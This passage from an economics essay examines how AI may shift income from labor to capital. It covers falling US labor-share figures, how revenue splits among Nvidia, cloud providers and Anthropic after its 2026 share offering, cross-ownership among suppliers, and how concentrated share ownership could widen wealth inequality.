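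Korinek and Suh extend their model in two ways that have opposite effects on wages. If a tenth of output goes to owners of a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years even when automation is slow. If AI also speeds up research, wages can grow explosively along with output. Korinek and Suh think both forces are likely, but they did not model them together.

### If some human work stays essential

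Labor's share of income can rise instead if people remain necessary for something that buyers can't do without. Suppose every household always buys one unit of computing and one unit of nursing, and each costs 50. Machines do all the computing and people do all the nursing, so the labor share is 50 percent. If the price of computing then falls to 5, nursing accounts for 50 of the 55 each household spends, and the labor share rises to 91 percent. Economists call this the Baumol effect, and Trammell accepts that the labor share could rise in this way if AI turned out to be very productive but still left human bottlenecks.

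To hold up labor's share of income, work has to meet two conditions. AI must be unable to copy it at any price, and people must want more of it as they get richer, or at least keep buying it as it gets more expensive. Thompson and colleagues cite athletes as an example of work AI can't copy, since spectators care about human struggle. But the economy could grow indefinitely without more athletes, so sport alone wouldn't hold up the labor share. Health care and education are better candidates, because people spend a larger part of their income on them as they get richer.

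Restrepo doubts that patients would insist on a human. He imagines an AI therapist as skilled as the best in the world, available at any hour and never tired, and asks who would still choose a person. He is probably right about diagnosing a sick child, but it is harder to say for nursing the old or teaching small children, where families pay partly for a person's company.

A society could also reserve some jobs for people by law or custom. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. In their model, enough of these jobs can keep wages growing even when machines could do everything, though society gives up a growing share of its potential output. They suspect that some of these jobs would be hard to protect. For example, if AI judges were clearly fairer than human ones, defendants would have good reason to ask for them.

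### What the American figures show

So far, workers' pay has risen even as their share of income has fallen, and Autor and Kausik argue that the falling share partly caused the rise in pay. The wage is the labor share multiplied by output per hour, so a technology that cuts the share can still raise the wage if it raises output per hour enough. They estimate that the falling share accounted for about 16 percent of American real wage growth from 1954 to 2019, and that further automation would raise average wages in all twelve countries they studied.

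The general point is sound, but the estimate is shaky because it depends on the units used to measure capital. With an elasticity of 1, output per hour in Autor and Kausik's formula equals the level of technology times k^(1 − labor share), where k here means capital per hour of work. If k is $250, cutting the labor share from 60 to 50 percent raises the wage by 45 percent. If the same capital is written as 0.25 thousand dollars, the same cut lowers the wage by 27 percent. Autor and Kausik also warn that their result assumes competition. If the labor share falls because firms have gained market power, they expect wages to fall too.

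Employees' pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Commerce Department figures reported in Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which their share was less than half. The rest includes income to owners of capital, but also what the self-employed earn, some taxes, and the cost of replacing worn-out equipment.

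The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes another measure of the labor share, which covers businesses outside farming and includes an estimate of what the self-employed earn by working. It was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (*Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). The two measures count different things, so a figure from one can't be compared with an earlier figure from the other.

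The income of people who own the business they work in is hard to classify as wages or capital income. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economist Jared Bernstein describes research by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick on tax changes that encouraged many doctors, consultants and other professionals to take their earnings as business profits. Zidar and Zwick attribute about a third of the fall in the labor share to this relabeling, though these professionals may earn as much from their work as before.

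Most of the fall in labor's share of income happened before AI could have caused it. The Bureau's measure was 63.9 percent in early 2000, according to Popular Information, so it has dropped by about 11 points since then. In June 2026, Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share*, a study by economists at the New York Fed, put the drop since the pandemic at 1.6 points. The share fell another 0.9 points in the second quarter, bringing the drop since the pandemic to about 2.5 points, less than a quarter of the total. Economists have blamed the earlier fall on older kinds of automation, foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth of dominant firms.

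The New York Fed economists also found that, in its recent drop, the labor share followed much the same path as it had after recessions before 2000. The share fell within industries, rather than because business moved to industries that employ few people. This pattern doesn't require AI as an explanation, but it doesn't rule AI out either, since AI could also lower the share within many industries at once.

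Some economists see AI's influence on labor's falling share of income. In a report by S&P Global (2026), an economist at Navy Federal Credit Union says that spending on AI and data centers is tilting the economy toward capital, with the returns going mostly to shareholders. An economist at the bank ING says that AI has made firms productive enough to put off hiring. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, disagrees about productivity. He says in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* (Roytburg, 2026) that the gains behind labor's falling share largely came before the AI boom.

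The labor share falls whenever output per hour grows faster than pay after inflation. According to Daco's figures, output grew 1.7 percent in the second quarter while hours worked grew only 0.3 percent, and rising oil prices canceled out the increase in pay. An oil shock can therefore lower the labor share in the same quarter as an AI boom, and the size of the drop in the labor share isn't enough to determine how much each contributed. Building data centers also creates jobs in construction and manufacturing, so AI investment may be supporting some wages now, even if the finished machines later replace workers.

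Daco sees no reason why labor's share of income should stop falling at 50 percent as long as the gains stay with capital and a few firms. In the 1990s, a few technology firms also took most of the early gains, but cheaper software soon spread through the rest of the economy and wages rose. This may not happen with AI, because the software of the 1990s still needed people to use it.

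## Which owners collect the income: chips, data centers, models or their users

Even if labor's share of income falls to almost nothing, the shareholders of AI companies may not get what workers lose. In Drago and Laine's example, an AI system that costs $10,000 a year replaces an employee who costs at least $50,000. The firm that buys the system saves at least $40,000 a year, four times what it pays for the AI. If its competitors buy the same system, they will probably cut prices to compete for customers, and most of the saving will go to those customers. The firm's owners keep it only if something stops rivals from undercutting them, such as a patent, a license or a famous brand.

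The $10,000 then passes along a chain of companies. A model company trains the AI, sells access to it, and rents compute from a cloud company. The cloud company owns data centers, fills them with chips from a designer such as Nvidia, and needs electricity and land. A company in this chain can charge much more than its costs only if it is hard for its customers to replace, just as the factory workers could demand high wages only while the owner needed them to run the factory.

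### Where a dollar goes now

Anthropic, which sells the AI model Claude, published its accounts in October 2026 before offering shares to the public. In the first half of the year, it took in $16.3 billion and spent 55 percent of that on compute and infrastructure, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts its adjusted operating profit at $1.62 billion, or 10 percent of revenue, which leaves about 35 percent for all other expenses. The adjusted figure overstates profit because it leaves out the shares that Anthropic gives its employees as pay. Under standard accounting rules, the company lost about $80 billion, but nearly all of that came from a rise in the value of notes that investors could convert into shares.

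Some of the 35 cents also goes to cloud companies, which sell Claude to their own customers. Anthropic pays them a fee on nearly half of its sales, according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026).

Nvidia keeps far more of each dollar. In the quarter ending October 25, 2026, it reported revenue of $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data centers. Of each dollar, it spent about 25 cents on making its products and 8 cents on research and overheads, which left an operating profit of 67 cents. Net income was $65.3 billion, or 56 cents per dollar of revenue. The American securities regulator is looking into possible accounting issues at Nvidia, as Tangermann (2026) reports in *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for “Accounting Issues”*, so these figures are less certain than is usual for a large company.

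*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in nearly the same quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted margin of 11 percent, or a profit of about $1.8 billion. Nvidia's operating profit was some 42 times as large. But Nvidia sells to most of the industry, while Anthropic is only one of several model companies, so it is fairer to compare what each makes on a dollar of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic spends 55 cents of that dollar on computing. If just 15 of those cents end up buying Nvidia's equipment, Nvidia makes about 10 cents, nearly as much as the 11 cents Anthropic makes. For work that runs on Nvidia's chips, the true amount spent on its equipment is probably well above 15 cents, because chips and other equipment account for around 80 percent of a data center's cost, by Tully's figure. Some of Claude's work runs on chips from Google, Amazon and AMD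 instead.

The large cloud companies have long contracts with fixed minimum payments. Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon at least $110 billion and Microsoft nearly $45 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The last contract ends in 2036. With other suppliers included, Anthropic's commitments had reached roughly $900 billion by November, though it can cancel some of them, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

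These contracts put most of the risk on the model company's shareholders. If competition forced Anthropic to cut its prices by 20 percent and it sold no more than before, it would take in 80 cents for every dollar it used to take in. Its costs would still be 90 cents, so a profit of 10 cents would become a loss of 10 cents. The cloud companies would still get their 55 cents, as long as Anthropic could pay. When demand grows faster than the bill for compute, the model company gains. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on infrastructure, and by the second quarter of 2026 it earned more than two dollars.

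Owning a data center doesn't guarantee a good income. Anthropic may end a $34.9 billion contract with the small cloud company Lambda, which missed a deadline, according to the technology analyst Nick Patience. Bonds from CoreWeave, another specialist cloud company, yield around 15 percent, which means lenders see a serious risk of not being repaid. Model companies lack working capacity, with chips and power already in place, and big companies with cheap finance can build it more reliably. In a survey Patience cites, 62 percent of companies using Claude said usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. Some of those limits were the allowance in the customer's plan, so the survey overstates the shortage.

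Electricity and land are also scarce in some places. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) describes how Ireland's energy regulator rewrote its rules for connecting data centers because their demand was straining the grid, and how a lack of grid capacity in London delayed new housing. But scarcity makes owners rich only if they can raise the price. Where the state sets the charges for using the grid, a shortage produces a queue, which benefits those who already have a connection. But the owner of a well-connected plot can charge whatever a buyer will pay.

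### How much model companies can charge

Anthropic already charges customers far more than it costs to run its models for them. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company spent $2.4 billion answering customers' requests in the first half of 2026 and $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research. These figures add up to more than Zinner's 55 percent of revenue, so the split is approximate. But it suggests that Anthropic takes in nearly seven dollars for each dollar it spends serving customers, then spends much of the difference on developing its next model.

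Low profits today are therefore poor evidence about long-run profits. A company that gained a permanent lead could cut its research spending and keep the savings as profit. If several companies stayed level and stopped improving their models, they would probably compete prices down toward the cost of running the models.

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several could, such as a town's water supply. Such markets typically have high development costs and a low cost per customer. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib reject the label for AI in *AI Is Not A Natural Monopoly* (2025).

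Even when development costs are large, a big enough market probably has room for several sellers. Suppose a lab has to spend $20 billion a year on research to keep up. If customers spend $50 billion a year on AI, a second lab's research uses up 40 percent of that. If they spend $1 trillion, it uses up only 2 percent, and a rival can easily cover its research while charging less than the leader. This holds only if research budgets grow more slowly than the market. If every lab has to raise its research spending in step with its revenue to stay competitive, few will be able to afford it however large the market gets.

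The first few competitors make the most difference. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) uses a standard model of competition, named after the economist Cournot, in which each company decides how much to sell given what the others are selling. As an example, suppose a task costs an AI company $10 to do, and customers want 90 million tasks a year minus one million for every dollar of the price. A single seller makes the most money by charging $50. Adding sellers changes the result as follows:

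| Sellers | Price per task | Sellers' total profit | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $1.60 billion | $0.80 billion |
| 2 | $37 | $1.42 billion | $1.42 billion |
| 4 | $26 | $1.02 billion | $2.05 billion |
| 10 | $17 | $0.53 billion | $2.64 billion |
| 25 | $13 | $0.24 billion | $2.96 billion |

Buyers gain the difference between what the tasks are worth to them and what they pay. Going from one seller to four cuts the price by $24, while going from ten to twenty-five cuts it by only about $4. The model suits an industry whose sellers are short of capacity. If sellers had ample spare capacity and nearly identical products, two might be enough to push the price close to $10.

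People can't charge more for a task than the price of having AI do it. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, build this into a model of the whole economy with three groups of workers. AI can replace the first group, such as routine programmers. The second group, such as machine learning engineers, builds AI. The third, such as nurses and managers, neither builds AI nor can be replaced by it. In the model, if AI companies compete, wages fall for the first group, rise faster than total output for the second, and rise in line with output for the third. A monopolist would charge more for AI, so firms would adopt it more slowly and the replaceable workers' wages would fall less, but total output would be lower.

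This gives workers who compete with AI a reason to prefer an AI monopoly, at least until someone taxes the gains and shares them. It also gives little support to the idea that owners of AI win automatically. In Jackson and Kanik's competitive case, AI companies make no profit, and all their revenue goes to the engineers who build the AI. But the model leaves out chips and data centers, so nobody in it can earn income from owning scarce ones. The engineers' high wages also depend on AI not learning to do their jobs.

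Kahn reports that about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay according to use, and that much of it comes under contracts that let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic is now offering discounts to customers who commit to a minimum over several years. Mowshowitz thinks its growth slowed in the third quarter partly because people disliked some versions of Claude while OpenAI had released an impressive rival. Revenue still grew 45 percent in three months, so customers can't have been leaving in large numbers. Marciniak points out that businesses adapt their data, security procedures and staff training to one provider, which makes switching expensive. AI that is good at rewriting software may make switching cheaper.

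Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit prices. Any company with enough chips can sell access to such a model, so competition keeps the price close to the cost of the compute. If these models match the best private ones a year later, a private company can charge extra only for work that last year's models did badly. That advantage might be worth a lot in scientific research and very little in translation. This competition takes income from model companies but not from chipmakers, since open-weight models need chips too.

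To earn high rents for many years, a model company would need an advantage that rivals can't copy. Secret methods could be one, but researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs. Size could be another, and Marciniak describes a cycle in which more compute leads to better models, which attract customers, whose payments buy more compute. Investors can break the cycle by giving a newcomer enough money to start.

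AI that speeds up its own development might create a more durable lead. Suppose two labs both double their AI's ability every six months, and one is three months behind. The leader's AI is then always about 1.4 times as capable. Now suppose each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so they take 6 months, then 3, then 1.5. After a little over eleven months, the leader has finished its fourth doubling and the other lab hasn't finished its second, so the leader's AI is almost five times as capable. Mowshowitz reads building this kind of AI as Anthropic's core business plan, and says the company expects to lose to rivals if it doesn't succeed.

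In that case, a small lead would be very valuable, and the economics of ordinary competition would not apply well. But progress may also depend on experiments that need a lot of compute. If so, faster AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for chips, and the leader might have to share its gains with whoever supplied them.

### If intelligence becomes cheap

Some people object that AI companies can't be the main winners because they are making intelligence plentiful, and therefore cheap. On this view, income goes to whatever remains scarce. Suppose customers will pay $100 for a piece of AI work, and data centers can only do a fixed amount of it. If three companies offer equally good models for $5, the data center owners can charge up to $95. If new data centers then open but have to compete for chips, most of the $95 goes to the chipmaker. Later it might go to the owners of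 power stations, or leave the AI industry altogether. For example, if AI makes it cheap to invent medicines, hospitals able to run trials might get more of the money.

The objection is a good reason to doubt that the shareholders of today's model companies will collect most of the income. It is a weaker reply to the claim that owners in general will collect it, because power stations, land and patents also have owners. Workers would benefit only if what stays scarce is something people do, like the nursing in the earlier example.

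High profits also attract competitors, so a bottleneck may not last. Google and Amazon, both Nvidia customers, already design their own chips. Nvidia expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, to fall from 74.8 percent to between 71 and 72 percent next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). More expensive parts or a product launch could explain a drop of that size, so it is weak evidence that the scarcity has moved elsewhere. Nvidia has also increased its commitments to its suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion, so it would have a problem similar to Anthropic's if demand for chips fell.

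A company's profits also don't measure how much its shareholders gain, because people who buy shares pay in advance for the profits they expect. Nvidia's net income doubled in a year, but its shares lost about 40 percent in the month to November 20, 2026. Anyone who had bought them in October lost money despite owning part of the most profitable stage of the chain. Tangermann links the fall to the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, the accounting investigation and investors' doubts about whether spending on AI will pay off.

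### Suppliers that are also shareholders

So far each stage has appeared as a separate company trying to get as much as possible from the others. In fact, several of Anthropic's suppliers own part of it, and some also lend it money, sell its models or compete with it. The main ties, from Zinner, Rijo and Sean, and from Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, are:

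| Company | What it supplies | What it owns | Other ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Cloud capacity and chips | 14.6% of the stock | Sells Claude, has rival models, offers more financing |
| Google | Cloud capacity and chips | 13.4% of the stock | Sells Claude, has rival models, offers more financing |
| Microsoft | Cloud capacity | A smaller stake | Sells Claude, has rival models |
| Nvidia | Chips, through cloud companies | A smaller stake | Sells chips to Anthropic's rivals |
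| Broadcom | Leased equipment | About $1 billion of shares | Offers loans to pay the rent on that equipment |

Amazon's claim on Anthropic's shares was worth about $152.8 billion at the public offering price, according to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Seven chip and cloud companies, including all those in the table except Amazon, bought another $26 billion of shares alongside the offering. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its non-voting shares as mainly "strategic business partners", so the suppliers have a claim on profits but generally no vote.

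These stakes weaken competition between rival models. Suppose Google would make $20 in profit on a $100 contract for its own model, Gemini, but the customer chooses Claude. If Anthropic makes $10 in profit on the contract, Google's 13.4 percent share of that is worth $1.34. If Anthropic also spends $30 of the contract revenue on Google's cloud, and Google keeps $9 of that as profit, Google recovers about half of the $20 it lost. It would still rather win the customer, but it has less reason to start a price war.

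A small stake changes a company's incentives much less when the company is a supplier and the stake is in its customer. If Google charges Anthropic one dollar more for compute, Google gains a dollar and its share of Anthropic's profit falls by about 13 cents, so it still has a strong reason to raise the price. Google and Amazon also have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw further financing. Zinner cautions that having these rights isn't evidence that suppliers have used them to pressure Anthropic.

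Cross-ownership also makes it harder to tell how much of the suppliers' income comes from demand for AI. When a chipmaker invests $10 in a model company that spends it on the chipmaker's chips, the chipmaker's revenue rises by $10 even though no customer has bought more AI. At Nvidia's margins, those chips cost about $2.50 to make, so that is what the chipmaker effectively pays for $10 of shares, unless it could have sold the same chips to someone else for cash, in which case it effectively pays $10.

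Anthropic has many real customers, but $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year from September 30, 2026. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate, and the company also has to pay staff and other costs. Unless revenue keeps growing fast, investors will pay for some of what its suppliers earn. The company kept about $117 billion from the share sales, so it can cover any shortfall for a while.

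Shareholders of Amazon or Google depend less on which stage collects the income, because the two companies own part of several. If model companies earn high rents, Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic gain value, and if competition lowers the price of models, both can still profit from cloud capacity. Their shareholders are less protected against a general fall in demand for AI, which would hurt the shares, the loans and the supply contracts at the same time.

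Outsiders can't easily work out how large that combined risk is. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and counted eighteen relationships, only four of which both sides had named. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion.

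## How many people own AI capital, and whether the number shrinks

Millions of people own a little of Amazon and Google through retirement accounts, so some of the income from AI already goes to ordinary households. How much this matters depends on how many people own AI capital and how much each of them owns. Writers who expect owners to gain often have very different owners in mind.

Drago and Laine's aristocracy consists of AI trillionaires. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, imagine an even smaller group. They argue that AI makes information more profitable, but mainly for those with enough capital to use it on a large scale, and that any two such firms become stronger by combining. At the extreme, very few actors, or only one, hold the power, which they call a "capital singularity". Their argument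 relies on the big assumption that every combination pays off. Mergers often disappoint, and governments can block them.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect the gains to go to a narrow group, such as the owners of AI labs and data centers. A Fortune article about the economist Joseph Stiglitz compares today's winners to the factory owners who grew rich in the Industrial Revolution while wages stagnated. Other writers describe a broader group of beneficiaries that includes anyone with savings, or everyone in a country.

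| Owners | Who describes them | How they come to own so much |
|---|---|---|
| One actor or very few | Vincent and colleagues | Holders of capital and information keep combining |
| A few AI trillionaires | Drago and Laine | They own a lot when AI replaces labor, and nobody can catch up |
| Owners of AI labs, data centers and platforms | Growiec and colleagues, Fortune | Training costs so much that only a few companies can compete |
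| Founders and early staff | Laine, in his rich and static Norway | They joined an AI company early, or have an uncle who did |
| Wealthy private investors | Trammell | They save more, earn more and can buy into private companies |
| Everyone with shares or a pension | Alexander | They invest part of their income |
| Whole countries | Drago and Laine, on the real Norway | The state invests on its citizens' behalf |

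The labor share could be near zero both in a country owned by a few trillionaires and in one where every citizen had a stake in a state fund. We can therefore learn very little from the labor share about whether a few owners or all citizens would gain.

### Who owns American shares

*$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead* (Liverance, 2026) reports Federal Reserve figures for the second quarter of 2026. The richest tenth of American households owned 88 percent of the stocks and mutual funds that households held outside pensions and retirement accounts. The next 40 percent owned 11 percent, and the poorer half owned 0.6 percent. The Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* gives the poorer half 1.1 percent for the first quarter, which doesn't change the overall pattern. Counting retirement accounts as well lowers the top tenth's share only to about 82 percent.

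Holdings are also very unequal within the top tenth. The richest 1 percent own more than half of household stock wealth, according to International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%* puts their holdings at $28.3 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, and its *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%* shows that $13.3 trillion of that belonged to the richest 0.1 percent. That is almost half of what the top 1 percent own and about a quarter of all the shares in these statistics. The richest 0.1 percent are roughly 130,000 households, which hold an average of about $100 million each.

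Far more people own at least something. In the Fed's 2025 survey of family finances, 56 percent of families had some stock, including through funds and retirement accounts (Beren 2026, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*). Trammell wrote that the number of Americans without any stock had been falling, but the share of families without any has since risen slightly, from 42 percent in 2022 to 44 percent in 2025. Only 19 percent of families own individual shares directly. Half of those families have less than $30,000 worth, but a few enormous portfolios pull the average up to $524,300.

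Hardly any of these families could live on their shares. A $1 million portfolio that pays 4 percent a year brings in $40,000. According to Liverance, 21.5 percent of families are worth at least $1 million, but that includes their homes, so probably fewer than a fifth have that much in investments. If AI raised the return to 20 percent, $200,000 would bring in the same $40,000. International Business Times' *Key Takeaways From The Fed's 2025 Survey Of Consumer Finances* (2026) reports that the median family was worth $215,900 in 2025, though for many families much of that is a house. Very productive AI could therefore let more people live off capital, even as the richest pulled further ahead.

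Some kinds of pension let ordinary workers own AI capital. Traditional pensions, which promise a set income in retirement, belong mostly to people who aren't rich. The Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Benefit Pension Entitlements Held by the Top 0.1%* puts the richest thousandth's share of these rights at 1.6 percent, compared with about a quarter of stocks. But a teacher with such a pension usually gets the promised amount whether the fund's AI stocks double or halve. If they double, the gain goes mainly to the employer, who can pay less into the fund. Savers with a retirement account such as a 401(k) do get whatever their investments earn, but they usually contribute from their wages, so their contributions stop if their wages do.

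### When income moves to unequal owners

The labor share and the distribution of ownership together determine what a group receives:

group's share of income = (labor share × its part of wages) + (capital share × its part of capital)

Take a top tenth that earns 30 percent of wages and owns 90 percent of capital. When the labor share is 60 percent, the group gets 18 percent of all income from wages and 36 percent from capital, or 54 percent in total. If the labor share falls to 10 percent, it gets 3 percent from wages and 81 percent from capital, or 84 percent in total. Nobody in the group has worked harder or bought a single extra share. The result is very different if ownership is broader:

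| Top tenth's part of capital | Its share of income when the labor share is 60% | Its share of income when the labor share is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 54% | 84% |
| 50% | 38% | 48% |
| 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 10% | 22% | 12% |

As the labor share falls, a group's share of income moves toward its share of capital. If the top tenth owns only 10 percent of capital, a falling labor share makes incomes more equal, because only wages were unequal.

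If the poorer half of the population earns 20 percent of wages and owns 1 percent of capital, its share of income drops from 12.4 percent to 2.9 percent. The economy would have to grow more than fourfold for this group to have as much income as before. Many forecasters expect growth on that scale from AGI, so the poorer half might still end up better off, but it would be among the last to benefit.

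Stock ownership is more concentrated than ownership of capital as a whole, which includes houses. Beren (2026) reports in *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* that the richest 1 percent hold 32.5 percent of American household wealth, the highest figure since the Fed's records began in 1989, while the poorer half hold 2.3 percent. It is therefore an exaggeration to say that the top tenth of Americans own 90 percent of all capital today.

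Trammell thinks shares are the better guide to an automated economy. About half of what the poorer half own is real estate, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house doesn't help to make computers, robots or energy. He doubts that the land under it might become valuable. The price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so buyers are mostly paying for the building and for living near other people. Living near other people would be worth less if the city's jobs disappeared.

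The largest differences among capital owners are within the top tenth. The economist Paul Krugman (2026) argues in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* that these differences make a falling labor share a bigger problem, because most of the extra income goes to a small class of extremely wealthy people whose financial and political dominance he already considers too great.

By the formula, if the richest thousandth of the population own a quarter of all capital, a fall in the labor share from 60 to 10 percent raises their capital income from 10 to 22.5 percent of national income. If everyone in the top tenth owned the same amount instead, the capital income of a thousandth of the population drawn from that group would rise from 0.36 to 0.81 percent. The top tenth as a whole would get 84 percent in both cases.

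Krugman's argument holds even if AI can't replace most workers. He points out that spending on data centers is crowding out house and factory construction, and that a data center employs very few people for the capital it uses. This lowers the demand for labor, so he expects slower wage growth, and possibly falling wages, but probably not mass unemployment. The crowding out would end with the building boom, but the same people would still own the shares.

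In an earlier essay, *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, Krugman (2026) asks readers to imagine that AI had arrived in the America of the 1950s or 1960s, when wealth was much more equal. This amounts to comparing the first row of the table with one further down. The same machines, with the same effect on the labor share, would have affected inequality much less.

### Whether the richest pull away

The examples so far hold each group's share of capital fixed. Those shares would probably change, first because people who lose their wages would have to live on their savings. Imagine two families who need $50,000 a year, have no other income and earn 10 percent on their savings. The first has $600,000. It earns $60,000 in the first year, spends $50,000 and reinvests the rest, and after ten years it has about $760,000. The second has $300,000. It earns $30,000 in the first year and has to sell $20,000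 of stock, so it earns less the next year, and it runs out of money in the tenth.

With these numbers, families above $500,000 get richer indefinitely, while families below it sell their shares, mostly to those above. The number of owners would shrink even if everyone had the same information and earned the same returns. A state payment that covered the second family's living costs would prevent this.

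Trammell, who wrote his essay with Dwarkesh Patel, expects inequality to keep growing even among people who can live comfortably on their capital. He measures inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and, by his estimate, well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares.

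If all income came from capital and everyone's wealth were in the same index fund, the income Gini would rise to 0.75, the same as the wealth Gini. Since people with little wealth own few shares, Trammell suggests that it might settle at about 0.95. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But the Gini would settle only if everyone faced the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return, and if no disaster wiped out some fortunes and spared others.

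A little algebra shows what happens when saving and returns differ. Someone with no wages who earns a return r on their wealth and saves a fraction s of it gets richer at a rate of s × r a year. If a rich person saves s1 and earns r1, and a poorer one saves s2 and earns r2, then after t years:

ratio of their wealth = starting ratio × exp((s1 × r1 − s2 × r2) × t)

where exp(x) is the number 2.718 raised to the power x. The following cases use made-up but not extreme numbers:

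| Rich person | Poorer person | Ratio after 25 years, times the starting ratio | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves 50%, earns 10% | Saves 50%, earns 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Saves 80%, earns 10% | Saves 50%, earns 10% | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| Saves 50%, earns 10% | Saves 50%, earns 8% | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Saves 80%, earns 10% | Saves 50%, earns 8% | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| Saves 80%, earns 50% | Saves 50%, earns 40% | 148 | about 22,000 |

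The last row differs from the one above it only in the general level of returns. The two people have the same saving habits as before, and the rich person's return is still a quarter higher than the poorer person's. If AI made capital grow much faster, differences that hardly matter over a lifetime today would become enormous within a few decades.

Alexander expects everyone to earn the same return. In that case, the second row applies if the rich save more, and the first applies if they don't. There is good evidence that they do. Trammell notes that saving rises with income all the way up the income scale, so the poor having to spend everything on necessities can't be the only reason.

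The evidence on whether richer investors earn higher returns is mixed. Thomas Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010, and thought this was because they could afford better managers and had access to more investments. AI might remove the advantage of better managers. Trammell's main reason to think the rich would still earn more is that some of the fastest-growing companies are private, and ordinary savers generally can't buy into them.

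The share of American corporate capital in private firms has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. Trammell, like others who have studied the change, attributes it mainly to companies whose value lies in ideas rather than equipment. An outsider can count machines, but judging an unpublished algorithm takes expensive research, and publishing the details would help competitors. Large investors can pay for that research. Trammell adds that if a few people owned nearly everything, companies would have little reason to go public just to raise "everyone else's nickels".

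The 19 percent includes every closely held corporation, from AI startups to family-owned car dealers, so it is weak evidence about AI. Anthropic's public offering is evidence against the trend, since it suggests that a company with huge compute bills still seeks money from public investors. But the value of Amazon's stake at the offering price implied that Anthropic was worth roughly a trillion dollars. People who first bought shares then had missed all the growth up to that point, though Amazon's shareholders, many of them ordinary savers, had benefited from some of it.

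Today, wages limit how far the rich can pull ahead of everyone else, partly because wages rise when the rich save more, as in Trammell's story of the oases. Wages also let people start building wealth with nothing. A 25-year-old who has $10,000 and saves $5,000 from a salary increases their wealth by half in one year, which a billionaire could do only with an extraordinary return on investment.

Some of today's inequality is between young and old. Liverance reports that 32.3 percent of families headed by someone aged 55 to 64 are worth at least $1 million, compared with 21.5 percent of all families. Many young people with few shares will own more by the time they retire, but if wages disappeared, they would lose their main way of acquiring them. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and a higher return on capital doesn't help someone who has none. Without wages, they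 would remain without wealth unless their parents or the state gave them some.

Today, founders who start with little money do much to break up old fortunes. Like Laine, Trammell expects this to end once AI systems are the entrepreneurs, because the AI's owner would also collect the founder's share of the company.

He also expects wars and extravagant heirs to break up fewer fortunes than they did in the past. AI might help keep the world stable, longer lives would mean fewer inheritances, and trusts already let people control, even after death, how fast their descendants spend. Families would have a strong reason to use trusts, since an heir who wasted the fortune could never earn it back in an economy without wages. This is the most speculative part of the argument, and the arrival of AGI could itself disrupt property ownership as much as a war.

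Attitudes to risk could narrow ownership even among people who start out equal. An investment with an even chance each year of doubling or losing 60 percent gains 20 percent a year on average. But a person who stakes everything on it has only 80 percent of their money left after one good year and one bad year, while a person who stakes a third of their wealth each year and keeps the rest in cash has 107 percent. A third is the share recommended by the Kelly rule, a formula for how much to risk to get the fastest long-run growth. Trammell points out that if everyone saved equally and could buy the same investments, people who invested roughly by this rule would eventually own almost everything.

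### Spending, heirs and gifts

Taxes are the most obvious thing that could stop the spiral, and Trammell added several remarks about them in January 2026 in reply to economists. After Tom Holden pressed the point on social media, Trammell added that taxing consumption could also keep after-tax incomes from growing far apart. But capital itself would stay in few hands if the rich kept reinvesting.

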